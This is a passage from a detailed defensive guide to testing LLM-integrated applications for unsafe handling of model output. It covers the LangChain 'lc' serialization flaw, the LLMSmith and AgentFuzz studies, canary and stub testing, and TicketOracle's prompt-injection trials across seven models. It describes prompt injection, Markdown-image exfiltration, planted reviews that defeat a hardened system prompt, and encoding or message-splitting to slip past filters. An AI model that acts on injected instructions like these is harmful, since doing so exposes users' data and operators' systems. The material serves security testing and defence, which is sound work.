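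The danger can lie in the structure of the data as well as in a single piece of text like the one in that agent. LangChain, the library from the database example, had a flaw of this kind. LangChain sometimes turns objects in a program's memory into plain data so that it can store or send them, then rebuilds the objects later. It marks its own objects with a reserved key, "lc", much as HTML marks tags with angle brackets. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), a record in an open database of software flaws, explains that LangChain failed to escape ordinary data that contained the same key. When LangChain read the data back, it treated an outsider's data as one of its own objects.

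The record gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) reproduces, lists two main consequences. If the application used what was then the default setting, an attacker could obtain secrets from the server's environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and access keys. An attacker could also create objects from LangChain's own packages with settings they chose, and some of these objects contact the network or open files when created. LangChain already blocked the creation of objects from other packages.

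According to the advisory, the most common route was the extra fields that accompany a model's response, which an attacker can influence by prompt injection. Some of LangChain's streaming functions internally converted these fields to plain data and back, so a developer could be exposed without calling the faulty functions directly. One streaming function was vulnerable only in its older version. LangChain fixed the flaw in December 2025, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

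Cyata, the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, stresses that it was in LangChain's core, not in an optional add-on. LangChain's JavaScript edition also failed to escape the reserved key, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68665*. The repetition suggests that the design made the mistake easy, since programmers must remember to escape the key wherever their code writes such data.

### How often model output reaches an interpreter

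A *taint-style vulnerability* is a flaw in which untrusted input flows into a sensitive operation. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a paper about servers that supply models with tools, cites several studies of these flaws in software built around models. Two of those studies looked for them systematically.

The earlier one is by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider runs code on someone else's machine. Their tool, LLMSmith, searched the source code of 11 frameworks (libraries for building applications around a model) for paths from functions that application developers call to functions that run code. One path began with a LangChain function for asking questions about a spreadsheet. LangChain prompted the model for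 Python code to answer the question and passed it to `exec`, which ran it.

Like the database in the earlier example, that function was working as designed. The danger came from running code that an outsider could influence, without isolating that code from the rest of the server. The team found 20 vulnerabilities in the 11 frameworks, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

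The team then attacked 51 applications that seemed likely to use such functions and succeeded against 17. An outsider could run code on 16 of them and inject SQL into the other. The researchers chose the 51 for their likely weakness, so the success rate of one third doesn't apply to applications in general. The other 34 may not have handled output safely either, because the researchers say that random variation in the model's replies, defences against malicious prompts, isolation and network restrictions can all stop an attack. The study dates from the time of GPT-3.5, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but it showed early on that popular frameworks passed model output straight to an interpreter.

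*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Fengyu Liu and colleagues, presents a tool called AgentFuzz. It finds each place in an agent's code that calls a dangerous function, and works backwards to see which of the agent's features lead there. It writes an ordinary request for one of those features, watches which code runs, and rewrites the request until the dangerous function runs. It then adds a harmless payload to the request, such as a command to print the number 1. Monitoring code inside the agent records whether the payload reaches the function.

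AgentFuzz examined 20 widely used open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, and found 828 calls to dangerous functions. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and a manual review confirmed every one. In a random sample of 83 calls that the tool had not reported, 78 were safe because users had no control over what reached the function. Another four were protected by strict checks, such as accepting only whole numbers. The last was a real flaw that AgentFuzz had missed because the payload reached the function only after a second message. If the other unreported calls resembled the sample, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, although a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

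A dangerous function in the code is therefore poor evidence of an attack path. Fengyu Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents, and only 10 of its 342 reports were real. Many of the false reports were about functions that the agent's own checks protected or that took input users couldn't control. LLMSmith also matched functions by name, so it sometimes connected pieces of code that never call each other. A tester can read the code to find out where to look, but still has to send a string along the path.

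A model might pass on a command to print a number but refuse a destructive one, so the researchers replaced the harmless payloads with harmful ones. They found that all 34 flaws were still exploitable. In 14 cases they had to add prompt injection to get past the model's instructions or its refusals, and in five they had to break out of a restricted environment. They also observed that agents' developers often told the model to reject dangerous requests where they could have added a check in the code. These results are for GPT-4o, and a newer model might refuse more often.

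The number of known cases has kept growing. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in software that uses language models. Some are flaws in the wider software ecosystem around models, so not all 116 involve a model's output reaching a sink.

### Replacing the model with a stub

A tester who can change the application's setup doesn't have to persuade a model to write anything. In *response substitution*, a small program called a stub takes the model's place in a test environment and returns a string that the tester has chosen. The rest of the application runs as usual. For the helpdesk, the test has six steps:

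1. Set up a copy of the application with invented tickets and test accounts, and make sure it can't send email or contact outside systems.
2. Record one genuine reply from the model service, including its JSON fields, its chunks and the reason it gives for stopping.
3. Write a stub that accepts the same requests and returns the recorded reply, and direct the application to the stub instead of the model service. The staff page should look the same as it did with the real model.
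4. Replace only the summary text in the stub's reply with the marker.
5. Open a ticket and save the string at every stage: the stub's log, the messages to the browser, the stored summary, the HTML in the page and the text on the screen.
6. Change one thing at a time and repeat. Useful variations include different chunk boundaries, a reply in a single piece, a reloaded page, and every other place where the application shows the summary.

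The test covers only the code that runs after the stub. If the tester edits the reply as it arrives in the browser, the server's filters and the code that saves the summary have already run on the unedited reply.

A stub can return a tool call in the same way. In the TicketOracle tests, the attacks' success depended heavily on the model. A stub that returned a call to the web tool with the address of a harmless test server would have exposed the tool's missing restriction in one run, whichever model the owner had chosen.

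The first four of the five conditions for a successful attack reduce to two factors. One is q, the chance that an attacker gets a particular string into the model's raw output in one attempt. The other is h, which is 1 if the application then delivers the string in working form and the sink interprets it, and 0 otherwise.

A stub ensures that the string is in the output, so the test measures h. Because no model is involved, one run is normally enough for each string and setup. Developers can keep the stub and run the test automatically whenever they change the application.

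If the stub's marker turns bold on the staff page, h is 1 for that string and the page handles model output unsafely. The test has not shown that a customer can get the assistant to write the marker, so q could still be anything from 0 to 1. If the marker stays plain text, h is 0, and no model could make the page interpret that string in that setup. A different string might still get through. For example, a page that displays HTML tags as text may well turn Markdown links into working links, so the tester needs one marker for each kind of markup the page might accept.

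A stub test is also only as realistic as the reply the stub returns. The LangChain advisory demonstrates the flaw with a short program that puts the reserved key directly in the data, without any model. This is response substitution on a small scale, and it proves that LangChain mishandled the key. Whether an outsider could get the key into a particular application depends on which fields the model service returns and how the application fills them. A tester who invents a field that the service never sends could report a flaw that nobody can reach. The next test therefore has to put the real model back and send the marker in through a ticket.

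## How can a harmless marker prove that the path exists?

A *canary* is a unique, harmless string that a tester sends in place of a payload to find out where the text goes and whether any software acts on it. With the real model back in place, the tester submits a ticket containing the canary as a customer and watches the staff page.

### Designing a canary

A canary consists of an identifier and a construct. The identifier is a random string that the tester uses only once. The construct is the smallest harmless piece of syntax that the suspected sink would treat differently from plain text. For a web page, a bold tag is enough:

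`hv3<b>kzt</b>8wq5`

Without its tags, this canary is one of about 3.7 quadrillion possible strings of ten lowercase letters and digits. Domain names are not case-sensitive, so a lowercase identifier also works inside a web address.

Each source and each attempt needs its own identifier, and the tester keeps a private table of which account sent it, through which form, when and in what words. If bold letters appear in a weekly report three weeks later, the tester can use the table to trace them to one ticket. Kettle (2017), in *Cracking The Lens*, solved the same problem when testing large numbers of web servers by putting each server's name at the front of the address he sent it. Any lookup of that address then showed which server was responsible, though a random identifier is safer with a language model.

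The tag encloses only the middle of the identifier, so that different kinds of handling leave different traces:

| Raw model output | What the staff page shows | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `hv3<b>kzt</b>8wq5` | `hv3<b>kzt</b>8wq5` | The page displayed the tags as text |
| `hv3<b>kzt</b>8wq5` | hv3**kzt**8wq5 | The browser interpreted the tags |
| `hv3<b>kzt</b>8wq5` | hv3kzt8wq5 | The application removed the tags, or the page's styling hides the bold |
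| `hv3**kzt**8wq5` | hv3**kzt**8wq5 | The model switched to Markdown, which the page converted |
| No canary | No canary | The page remains untested |

Other sinks need other constructs. The last column below lists something else that could produce the same sign.

| Sink | Harmless construct | Sign of interpretation | Possible false sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser page | Bold tag around part of the identifier | The tags vanish and the letters turn bold | The page converts Markdown, or its own style is bold |
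| SQL engine | Expression that joins two halves of the identifier | The whole identifier appears in the result | The model joins the halves itself |
| Template engine | Multiplication inside the engine's brackets | The product appears | The model does the sum |
| Shell | Command that prints the identifier | The identifier appears in the command's output | The model predicts the output |
| HTTP client | Address on the tester's own host | The host records a request | A link scanner or preview service makes the request |

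A model will usually write a canary like bold text without objection, because bold text is ordinary formatting that models produce routinely. *Input Validation Testing*, a guide to testing ordinary websites, recommends input that is harmless but provokes a telltale response from the browser, such as a short script that opens an alert box. These scripts look like attacks, so a model or a content filter (a separate check that inspects text and may block it) may treat them as attacks, and if the prompt is blocked, the tester learns nothing about the page. In Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS*, the researchers sent a well-known test of this kind to their own bank's chatbot, and "something", as they put it, blocked the prompt.

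A security researcher who writes as aretekzs started with a harmless marker when testing a chatbot that replied in Markdown. The test string was the researcher's own name and a heading tag, and the page displayed a heading. The site also removed certain words that often appear in scripts, so a test that started with a script might have failed even though the page was rendering HTML.

If the owner also needs to know what a sanitiser would let through besides bold text, the tester can have the stub return other harmless markup, such as a tag with an inert attribute, or read the sanitiser's list of approved tags. Neither method requires a real model to write anything hostile.

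### What each observation proves

Suppose the tester's ticket complains about a printer and asks the assistant to quote the reference `hv3<b>kzt</b>8wq5` in full. The results can give three levels of evidence.

At the lowest level of proof, the tester finds the canary in the model's raw output, which shows that a customer can make the assistant write this string. If the canary also appears on the staff page with its brackets visible, that shows that the text reaches employees and that this page displayed the tag as text. Neither observation shows a flaw in the page.

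If the page shows the customer's original ticket beside the summary, the canary might be in the ticket and not in the summary. The browser's inspection tool shows which part of the page contains it. Alternatively, the ticket can give the canary in two halves and ask the assistant to join them, so that the complete canary appears only if the model wrote it.

The next level is interpretation, where the raw output contains the tags, but the staff page hides them and shows the letters between them in bold. The tester can now claim that a customer can use the assistant to put bold HTML on a page that employees read. That is normally enough to justify a repair, since the developer probably never meant customers to format the staff page. This result doesn't prove that a script would run or that any data could leave the system.

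*Out-of-band confirmation* is evidence of an effect that comes through a channel other than the model's reply, such as a server log or a request to the tester's own host. For the helpdesk, the tester replaces the bold tag with an image tag whose address is on a host the tester controls and contains a fresh identifier. The tester logs in as a test employee and opens the summary, and a second later the host records a request for that address. The tester can now claim that opening the summary makes an employee's browser contact an address chosen by a customer.

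That effect is small but real, because an outsider learns when someone read the summary and from which network. Willison (2026) describes a more serious use of the same mechanism in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*. An attacker tricks a chatbot into displaying a Markdown image whose address contains private data, and loading the image sends the data to the attacker's server. The tester's address contains only an identifier, so nothing private leaves the company. The request shows that the browser can make such a connection, but not that the model would put a customer's details into the address.

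Out-of-band evidence can also come from inside the company, from a database log or an application's own records, such as TicketOracle's audit log. These records may be the only evidence when a tool makes requests and never shows the user the result. A tester may therefore confirm an effect without having seen the canary anywhere. The tester then knows that some component acted on the text, but still has to find out which one.

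### What testing tools count as success

Reversec Labs' *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*, or Spikee, is an open-source toolkit that automates much of this work. It generates a set of test inputs and sends each one to the application through a short program called a target. A judge then checks the response to determine whether the attack succeeded.

Each test input specifies its judge. The default is the canary judge, which takes the canary string as its argument, according to Reversec Labs. A regular-expression judge looks for a pattern, such as a Markdown image with any address. Spikee also has judges that use another language model to check whether a response meets a criterion written in ordinary English. Those suit questions of meaning, such as whether advice is harmful. For a canary, a string search takes less computation and gives the same verdict every time.

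In *Spikee*, Capitella shows how the toolkit tests a demonstration webmail program that summarises a user's inbox. The inbox held a password-reset email, and a hostile email asked the model to include a Markdown image in the summary, with the reset code in the image's address. Spikee tried 60 versions of the hostile email and recorded 19 successful attacks (31.67 per cent).

In Capitella's test, an attack counted as successful if the canary appeared in the summary text. His target program called the web address that produces summaries and returned the text to the judge, without loading the webmail page in a browser. The 19 successes therefore show only that the model output the canary, not that a reset code would have left the inbox. If the page displays Markdown images as text instead of loading them, all 19 attacks would fail.

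The failed tests also failed because the model didn't produce the required text. Capitella framed the instruction in 15 ways, and seven of them failed in every version that used them, which was two to six versions each. A tester who had chosen only one of those seven would have learned nothing about the webmail page. Capitella warns that a low success rate doesn't make an application secure, partly because these tests don't adapt to the model's replies as a determined attacker would.

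Spikee lets testers write their own targets, so it could also check whether a browser interprets the marker. The target would open the page in an automated browser and return the summary's HTML as the browser had built it. That HTML contains `<b>` if the browser interpreted the bold tag and `&lt;b&gt;` if it displayed the tag as text, so the canary judge could search for the same string as before. A match would show that the browser interpreted the tag, whereas a match in the model's reply shows only that the model emitted it.

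The free scanner garak also works mainly from replies. Its stated purpose is to check whether a language model "can be made to fail". One of its tests checks whether the model will write an image whose address contains text from the conversation. Its detector for cross-site scripting searches the response for known script strings and fairly labels a match "potential" cross-site scripting. Yet in garak's scoring, 1.0 means a successful hit, "i.e. vulnerability found". That may be reasonable when only the model is being tested, but it would overstate the result for the helpdesk, because nobody has looked at the staff page.

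Another detector in the same set checks whether an image address in the reply contains data from the conversation and labels a match as actual exfiltration. But no data leaves until some software requests the image.

Some tools test only whether the model refuses. In NeuralTrust's test for unsafe outputs, a model passes if it refuses to generate unsafe content, including cross-site scripting, and fails if it generates it. A model could pass every time while its output goes to a page that renders any HTML, or fail every time in an application that displays everything as plain text.

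Even a search for a fixed string can mislead. DataRobot calls its check for a canary in the reply "objective and un-foolable", but the tool would count a refusal that quotes the canary as a successful hijack. That match is a false positive for hijacking, though a tester who wants to know about the page can still use it as good evidence that the model emitted the string.

In its AI Testing Guide, OWASP lists separate tests for prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and unsafe outputs. The guide is an incubator project, and Kumar's *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025* dates its first version to November 2025. According to a summary on the third-party site skills.cat, the test for unsafe outputs checks whether connected systems that process the output could suffer attacks such as cross-site scripting or SQL injection. A tester can't determine this from the model's reply alone.

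### When the model does the sum

Testers of template engines often send 7*7 inside the brackets that mark an expression. If 49 comes back, the engine has probably calculated it. This works well on an ordinary website because nothing else there does arithmetic on a visitor's text. But a language model can easily do the multiplication itself, so in an application that uses one, the 49 may have come from the model instead of the engine.

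The scanner in Escape's *Injection* asks a model to write several test strings word for word, including this expression. It then searches the response for the literal strings and for "49". Escape says that this is a pattern match and that the scanner doesn't render the response in a browser. The scanner flags a match as a medium-severity issue and attaches the prompt and the raw request and response so that a customer can check the finding. The scan is therefore a low-effort way to choose what to investigate. A "49" in the response could come from a template engine evaluating the expression, the model working out the answer itself, or a ticket number that contains those digits.

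A larger sum removes the coincidence. For example, 7319*4826 is 35,321,494, a number unlikely to turn up in a ticket summary by chance. It doesn't rule out the model, which may be able to do that sum as well. Several controls can:

- Compare the raw output with the finished page. If the raw output contains the expression and the page contains the product, some software after the model did the calculation. If the raw output already contains the product, the test shows nothing about the template engine.
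- Send the same sum without the brackets, as a plain-text control. If the product still appears, the model does sums for customers, and its appearance in the original test is weak evidence.
- Return the expression from a stub. There is then no model to do the arithmetic.
- Ask for something the model can't know. In a test environment, the owner can store a random value as a variable that the template engine can read. The canary names the variable, and its value can appear only if some software looked it up.

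The same comparisons work for a bold tag. If an identifier with no tags also appears in bold, the bold comes from the page's style or the model's tendency to add emphasis. If the raw output contains Markdown asterisks, the page has converted Markdown, which many chat pages do on purpose. The tester can then report that model output can format the page, but not that the page accepts HTML.

For a database or shell, the component's own log is the most direct check. It shows whether the query or command ran, even if the model could have guessed the result.

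### Who made the request?

A request to the tester's host is stronger evidence than a number in a reply, but many programs can send one without involving the staff page. If the assistant has a browsing tool, the model may open an address it finds in a ticket. Email systems open links to check for malicious pages, and chat programs fetch pages to make previews.

Many testers use Burp Collaborator, a service that gives them unique domain names and records any contact with them. To contact one, a program usually starts with a DNS lookup, which converts the name to a numerical address, and may then request a page or file over HTTP. PortSwigger, which makes Collaborator, writes that such contacts "may indicate" a vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *Burp Collaborator* treats a lookup as a reason to investigate further.

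Lookups are weak evidence partly because programs make them for many reasons. In *Introducing CoWitness*, Sullivan (2023) reports that he most often saw them come from protective equipment in front of an application, such as an intrusion-prevention system or a load balancer. A browser may also look up the names in a page's links before anyone clicks them. HTTP requests are more informative because they include the path requested and usually a *user agent*, a line of text in which the program identifies itself. In one test, Sullivan received a request for a file path he had never sent, and he concluded that the application's own code had made the request.

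The source of a lookup can also be misleading. Anil (2021) asked on PortSwigger's forum about a scan that had rated an issue as high severity and certain, although the lookup came from outside his company's network. Most computers ask a server called a resolver to do their lookups. Another company may run the resolver, and the log shows the resolver's address. An unfamiliar address therefore neither confirms nor refutes the finding.

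Timing gives a firmer test, because an effect can't come before its cause. In *Collaborator DNS interaction before request*, Nick (2023) describes a scanner that reported that its test for template injection had caused a DNS lookup, but the lookup was logged about six minutes before the scanner sent the test. He had ruled out time zones and checked the clock on his own machine. Either the clock on the service that logged the lookup was wrong or something else had looked up the name. If the tester's host logs both when it sends each ticket and when the requests that follow arrive, all the times come from one clock.

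Testers can also cause requests themselves. Mikhail opened his test content in his own browser and saw lookups from his internet provider, as he expected, and from a cloud server he didn't recognise (*Strange DNS calls on the Burp Collaborator*, 2020).

Separate identifiers help to sort out these possibilities:

| Identifier in the address | Where the tester puts it | What a request for it suggests |
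|---|---|---|
| `m4xk9tz2` | In an image tag that the assistant repeats in a summary | A page loaded the image, or another program found the address |
| `p7wd3hv6` | In a separate ticket, as an address in plain text | A tool, scanner or preview service follows addresses it finds |
| `r2jy8bn5` | Only in the tester's own records | The tester's software or unrelated traffic made the request |

Suppose the tester submits both tickets at 10:00 and leaves the staff page closed. At 10:01, the host records requests for `m4xk9tz2` and `p7wd3hv6` with a preview service's user agent. At 10:30, the tester opens both summaries as a test employee, and one second later a request arrives for `m4xk9tz2` alone. Only this last request is evidence about the staff page. A tester who checked only for contact with the host would have mistaken the 10:01 requests for proof that the path exists.

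The tester can strengthen the evidence by adding a random string to the user agent of the test employee's browser. A scanner elsewhere would not be expected to send that string, so if the request at 10:30 includes it, the test browser almost certainly made the request. Some applications fetch images through their own servers to protect readers, and the request then carries the server's user agent instead. The tester can also open the page several times and check whether a request follows each time, using a new identifier for each opening because the browser or server may save the image after the first load.

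If the assistant's browsing tool made the request, the tester may still have found something important, because an outsider has made a server contact an address of their choice. The next step is to test whether the tool will also contact internal addresses. Any flaw would be in the HTTP client, though, so repairing the staff page would not fix it.

### When nothing happens

A missing effect is also ambiguous because the model may have altered the canary, so the tester checks the raw output first. Some detectors also recognise altered copies. The detector in *Your prompt injection defense metric might be lying to you* looks for canaries that the model has reversed, broken up with separators or converted to Base64 or hexadecimal. For the helpdesk, a reversed canary would show that the ticket had influenced the model, but it wouldn't count as emitting the required string, because a browser ignores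 a bold tag written backwards.

Testing software can corrupt a canary before it reaches the model. Spikee can transform its test inputs in many ways, for example by replacing letters with digits. It therefore has a setting that leaves chosen parts of an input unchanged, and the canary should be one of them.

Sometimes the effect is only delayed. The helpdesk may email summaries to managers on Fridays or compile them into a monthly report. The tester should ask the owner how long the slowest of these processes takes and keep the host running at least that long. The same applies to canaries in documents, which may stay in storage until someone asks a related question.

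A sink is hardest to test when it is on a page the tester can't see. AppSec Labs advises following a model's output into notifications, logs, analytics and exported documents, and testing each place separately, because an application may encode text in the chat but not in an export. Escape points out that users also share chat transcripts by link, pass them to support staff and show them to administrators. During the tests of the bank's chatbot, the system automatically forwarded one conversation to a human agent. Positive Security noted that the attack would be more serious if the agent's software also rendered the HTML, but said it had not tested this.

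Ideally, the owner gives the tester an account that can open the hidden page. Otherwise, if the agreed scope covers that page and its readers, the tester can use an image canary, which triggers a request to a server the tester monitors when the image loads. The request would show that something had loaded the image, and the tester could ask the owner to match the request's time and user agent to an employee's session.

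A hidden page may be unsafe even if no request arrives from an image canary, because the page may have interpreted the tag while something blocked the request. A content security policy, a set of rules that a site sends to the browser, can stop a page from contacting unapproved hosts. Securitum recommends such a policy to stop pages from sending login tokens to attackers. Firewalls sometimes block well-known testing services, so PortSwigger regularly adds new domain names to Collaborator. Some assistants also limit outgoing requests. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this to prevent data from leaving, but it doesn't stop injected instructions from affecting a response, according to an OpenAI passage that Willison quotes.

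A positive control can reveal some of these blocks. The tester opens an address on the host directly from the test employee's computer, using another fresh identifier. If no request arrives, the network is blocking the host, and the image test could not have succeeded. If the request arrives, the page's policy may still have blocked the image, and the browser's error console will normally list any image the browser refused to load. An entry for the canary's address is evidence that the browser interpreted the tag, since it had to read the tag before it could block the image.

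## Do refusals, encoding or splitting decide whether an attack gets through?

When a canary never appears, the model may have refused to write it, or a content filter may have blocked it. Refusals and filters can prevent emission, the second of the five conditions for a successful attack, but they don't affect interpretation, the fourth, because the staff page processes a string the same way however hard it was to get the model to write it.

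### What refusals and filters respond to

Developers train chat models to decline requests that resemble harmful ones. The model receives only text, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation, and any documents or tool results. Unless that text describes the staff page, the model has no information about whether the page displays a tag as text or acts on it, and a description could be out of date.

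A content filter often has less information. Microsoft describes its Azure OpenAI filter as a group of classifiers (models that sort text into categories) that examine both the prompt and the reply. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists the standard categories as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with a severity from safe to high. Optional detectors check for attempts to manipulate the model, personal information and copied text or code, among other things. None of these results describes the program that will receive the reply. A script in a summary could run in an employee's browser even if the summary scored "safe" in all four standard categories.

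The "cyber" category in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers requests that could enable harm, such as malware or exploit development, and Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger it too. Because the category concerns what the request is about, it gives no reason to treat a string sent to the helpdesk's plain-text chat panel differently from the same string sent to a staff page that renders HTML.

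Filters can therefore block a harmless test script in an application that displays everything as plain text, or pass a harmful reply that looks ordinary. When the shop's chatbot gave away other customers' addresses, the text that reached the order system was only an order number. Singh and colleagues also point out that the model generates the payload in these attacks, whereas in a conventional web attack the attacker submits it directly. A filter that searches prompts for database commands misses a plain English request that the model later turns into a command.

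A filter can account for the sink if someone writes it for that sink. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examined the ready-made checks in Guardrails AI, a framework for checking a model's inputs and outputs, and found that most did not apply to their attacks. They identified one exception, a SQL check, which is useful because it examines the query the database is about to run.

### Encoded text

Filters that check text before a later component decodes it were a problem long before language models. MITRE's *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, describes programs that check input before converting it to its *canonical* form, the standard form in which the program will use it. In one example, a program checks that a file path begins with the name of an approved folder before working out where the path leads, so a path can pass the check and still lead outside that folder. MITRE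 advises developers to decode input before checking it and to avoid decoding it twice, since the second decoding can produce dangerous text that was never checked.

This advice is difficult to apply to a model's input. A conventional program has a few known decoders, which its developer can run before the check. A language model can decode, translate, complete or rephrase text in more ways than anyone could list, and it may do so on one attempt and not on the next, so no filter can reliably convert a prompt into the form the model will write. According to Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, the encoded script in the 2024 DeepSeek attack described earlier arrived in an uploaded file. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after discussing the report with the flaw's finder.

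After the model replies, the only decoders left are parts of the application, such as the JSON parser and the Markdown converter, so a developer can list them and put the check after the last one. OWASP's *Encode and Escape Data* likewise recommends leaving output encoding until last.

Disguising a request can also make an attack less reliable. Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but its score fell to 49 per cent with one disguise designed to get past filters and 32.3 per cent with another. Errors are a bigger problem for an injected script or query, which usually has to be exact, than for a disguised answer, which only has to be understandable. Encoding may therefore get a string past a filter but also make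 the model more likely to garble it. The balance between these effects depends on the model, and a tester can't predict it from the filter's verdict.

### Text spread over several messages

A filter may check each message by itself, but the model normally receives the whole conversation every time it replies. Suppose a customer gives the first half of a phone number in one message and the rest in the next. A filter for complete phone numbers catches neither message, yet the assistant's summary of the conversation may contain the whole number. The same can happen with anything that is recognisable only when complete. OWASP's *Input threats* accordingly lists separate controls for unwanted series of inputs and for anomalous inputs.

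Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a classifier works better when it sees a reply in context. Anthropic's previous system used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and neither could relate a reply to its prompt. The new *exchange classifier* evaluates each reply, as the model writes it, together with the rest of the conversation. Testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

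Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate was roughly half the old one's, but two cases are too few to measure it precisely. The two systems guarded different Claude models, though the researchers think this made little difference. The new classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run.

A later version passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that need more computation. It flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no single method that got highly detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the main testing programme had found such methods against an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

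These classifiers guard against dangerous knowledge, so the results don't measure protection against script or query injection. They do support the general point that a filter misses less when it checks more of the conversation. But even a filter that checks all of it runs before the application has finished processing the text. The application may then combine the model's reply with text from a database, convert it from Markdown or insert it into a larger query.

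The reliable place to check text is at the sink, after the application has decoded and assembled the final string. The sanitiser on the helpdesk's safe staff page already works this way, so it treats markup the same whether it came from one message or ten, or the model decoded it from something else. For a tool that fetches web addresses, the equivalent check runs on the address in the form the HTTP client will use, and runs again if a server redirects the request.

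### What seven models did in TicketOracle

TicketOracle is Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's concert assistant, which has an unguarded web tool. The attacker could use only the public chat and an endpoint that stores text about an event, such as a review. In every scenario the attacker supplied the target address, so the model didn't have to work one out.

Besides the four direct attacks described earlier, the researchers tested a fifth scenario in which the attacker planted a review containing an instruction, and the model read it when an ordinary user asked about the event. They accessed all seven models through the OpenRouter service at its default temperatures.

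Another test used a hardened version of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. This version listed the permitted addresses and event names and told the model to refuse anything else. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials.

| Model | Probe port | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
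|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama complied in every direct trial and two models never did, but GPT-oss and Gemini gave mixed results. They changed data in all ten trials when the address returned a confirmation and in none when it returned nothing, although the effect on the application was the same. The scoring can't explain this difference, because the empty-reply attack was easier to count as a success. It needed only an entry in the application's log. GPT-oss and Gemini evidently responded to something other than the harm, perhaps the wording or the form of the address.

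A model's resistance to direct requests also didn't reliably predict how it handled the planted review. Qwen and DeepSeek complied with almost every direct request, but the review never succeeded against them. GPT-oss never read out user records when the attacker asked directly, but the review succeeded against it five times out of ten under the ordinary prompt. The zero counts for the review may miss requests that a model made but didn't report.

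Under the hardened prompt, every direct attempt failed with every model. With the planted review, the same prompt reduced successful attacks on GPT-oss from five to none, but successful attacks on Llama rose from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider the Llama result more important, because a list of permitted addresses, a list of valid events and an instruction to refuse everything else were together not enough to stop the attack.

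The hardened prompt seems not to have protected Llama from a review written to get around it, but the results don't show that hardening made Llama more vulnerable. For the hardened test, the researchers also changed the review, adding a false notice that the list now included the internal address. The rise could have come from the new prompt, the new review or both, and a difference of four in ten trials could also be chance.

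The paper's explanation of the direct results, that the list catches forbidden addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them, is also doubtful. The list was part of the system prompt, so only the model could enforce it. If the application's code had checked each address against the list before making the request, the false notice would have had no effect, however Llama interpreted it.

The ten trials shared a single conversation, in which Claude Opus 4.6's refusals of the port probe shrank from long explanations to little more than single words. The earlier refusals may therefore have partly caused the later ones.

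The researchers didn't try to improve their prompts against the models that resisted, because they weren't studying new ways to break safeguards. They found that simple override phrases, like those that worked in Pedro and colleagues' database study, no longer worked reliably on the newer models. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore apply only to the prompts tested in April 2026. Anthropic's documentation already covers several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and a tester can't assume they would behave the same way.

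### Should the model's resistance count?

There is a good case for including a model's refusals in a finding's severity rating. If the rating ignored the gap between Llama and the two models that never complied, owners with very different exposure would get the same warning, and someone with ten flaws to repair would get little help deciding where to start. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian accept that checking queries may add little if the chosen model already refuses to write clearly destructive ones.

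They also argue against treating this behaviour as a guarantee, because it depends on the model, the provider, the context and the attacker's wording, and their own results support this. In some products the attacker can choose the model. A self-published report by vuvannam12082005 describes a since-fixed flaw in the chat product Genspark, which displayed the model's HTML without cleaning it. The author chose Gemini 3 Pro and thought that models such as Claude would be less likely to comply. This is one person's account, but where users can choose the model, offering a resistant one gives little protection because an attacker can pick another.

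The model can also change in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic lets developers send a refused request to another Claude model automatically. According to Anthropic, its own apps switch models without any setup, while developers using its API have to turn the feature on. An owner might turn it on to spare customers unnecessary refusals, but a second model will then try the requests that the first one refused. The second model may refuse too, but the string may still appear after the first refusal.

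Even a rare failure matters if an attacker can keep trying. A model that complies with an average of 1 in 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of complying at least once in 200 independent attempts.

These arguments are compatible if the finding records two facts separately. How the sink handles the string determines whether there is a flaw, and the model's measured resistance affects how urgently the owner should repair it. Suppose a stub has shown that the helpdesk's staff page renders HTML from the model, but the current model declined to write that HTML in every trial. The owner could reasonably repair a more exposed page first, but the finding should stay open, and the owner should review its priority whenever the model, the system prompt or the filter changes. If the sink can delete records or send money, even a low chance of a successful attack may justify an immediate repair.

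### What to record when the model refuses

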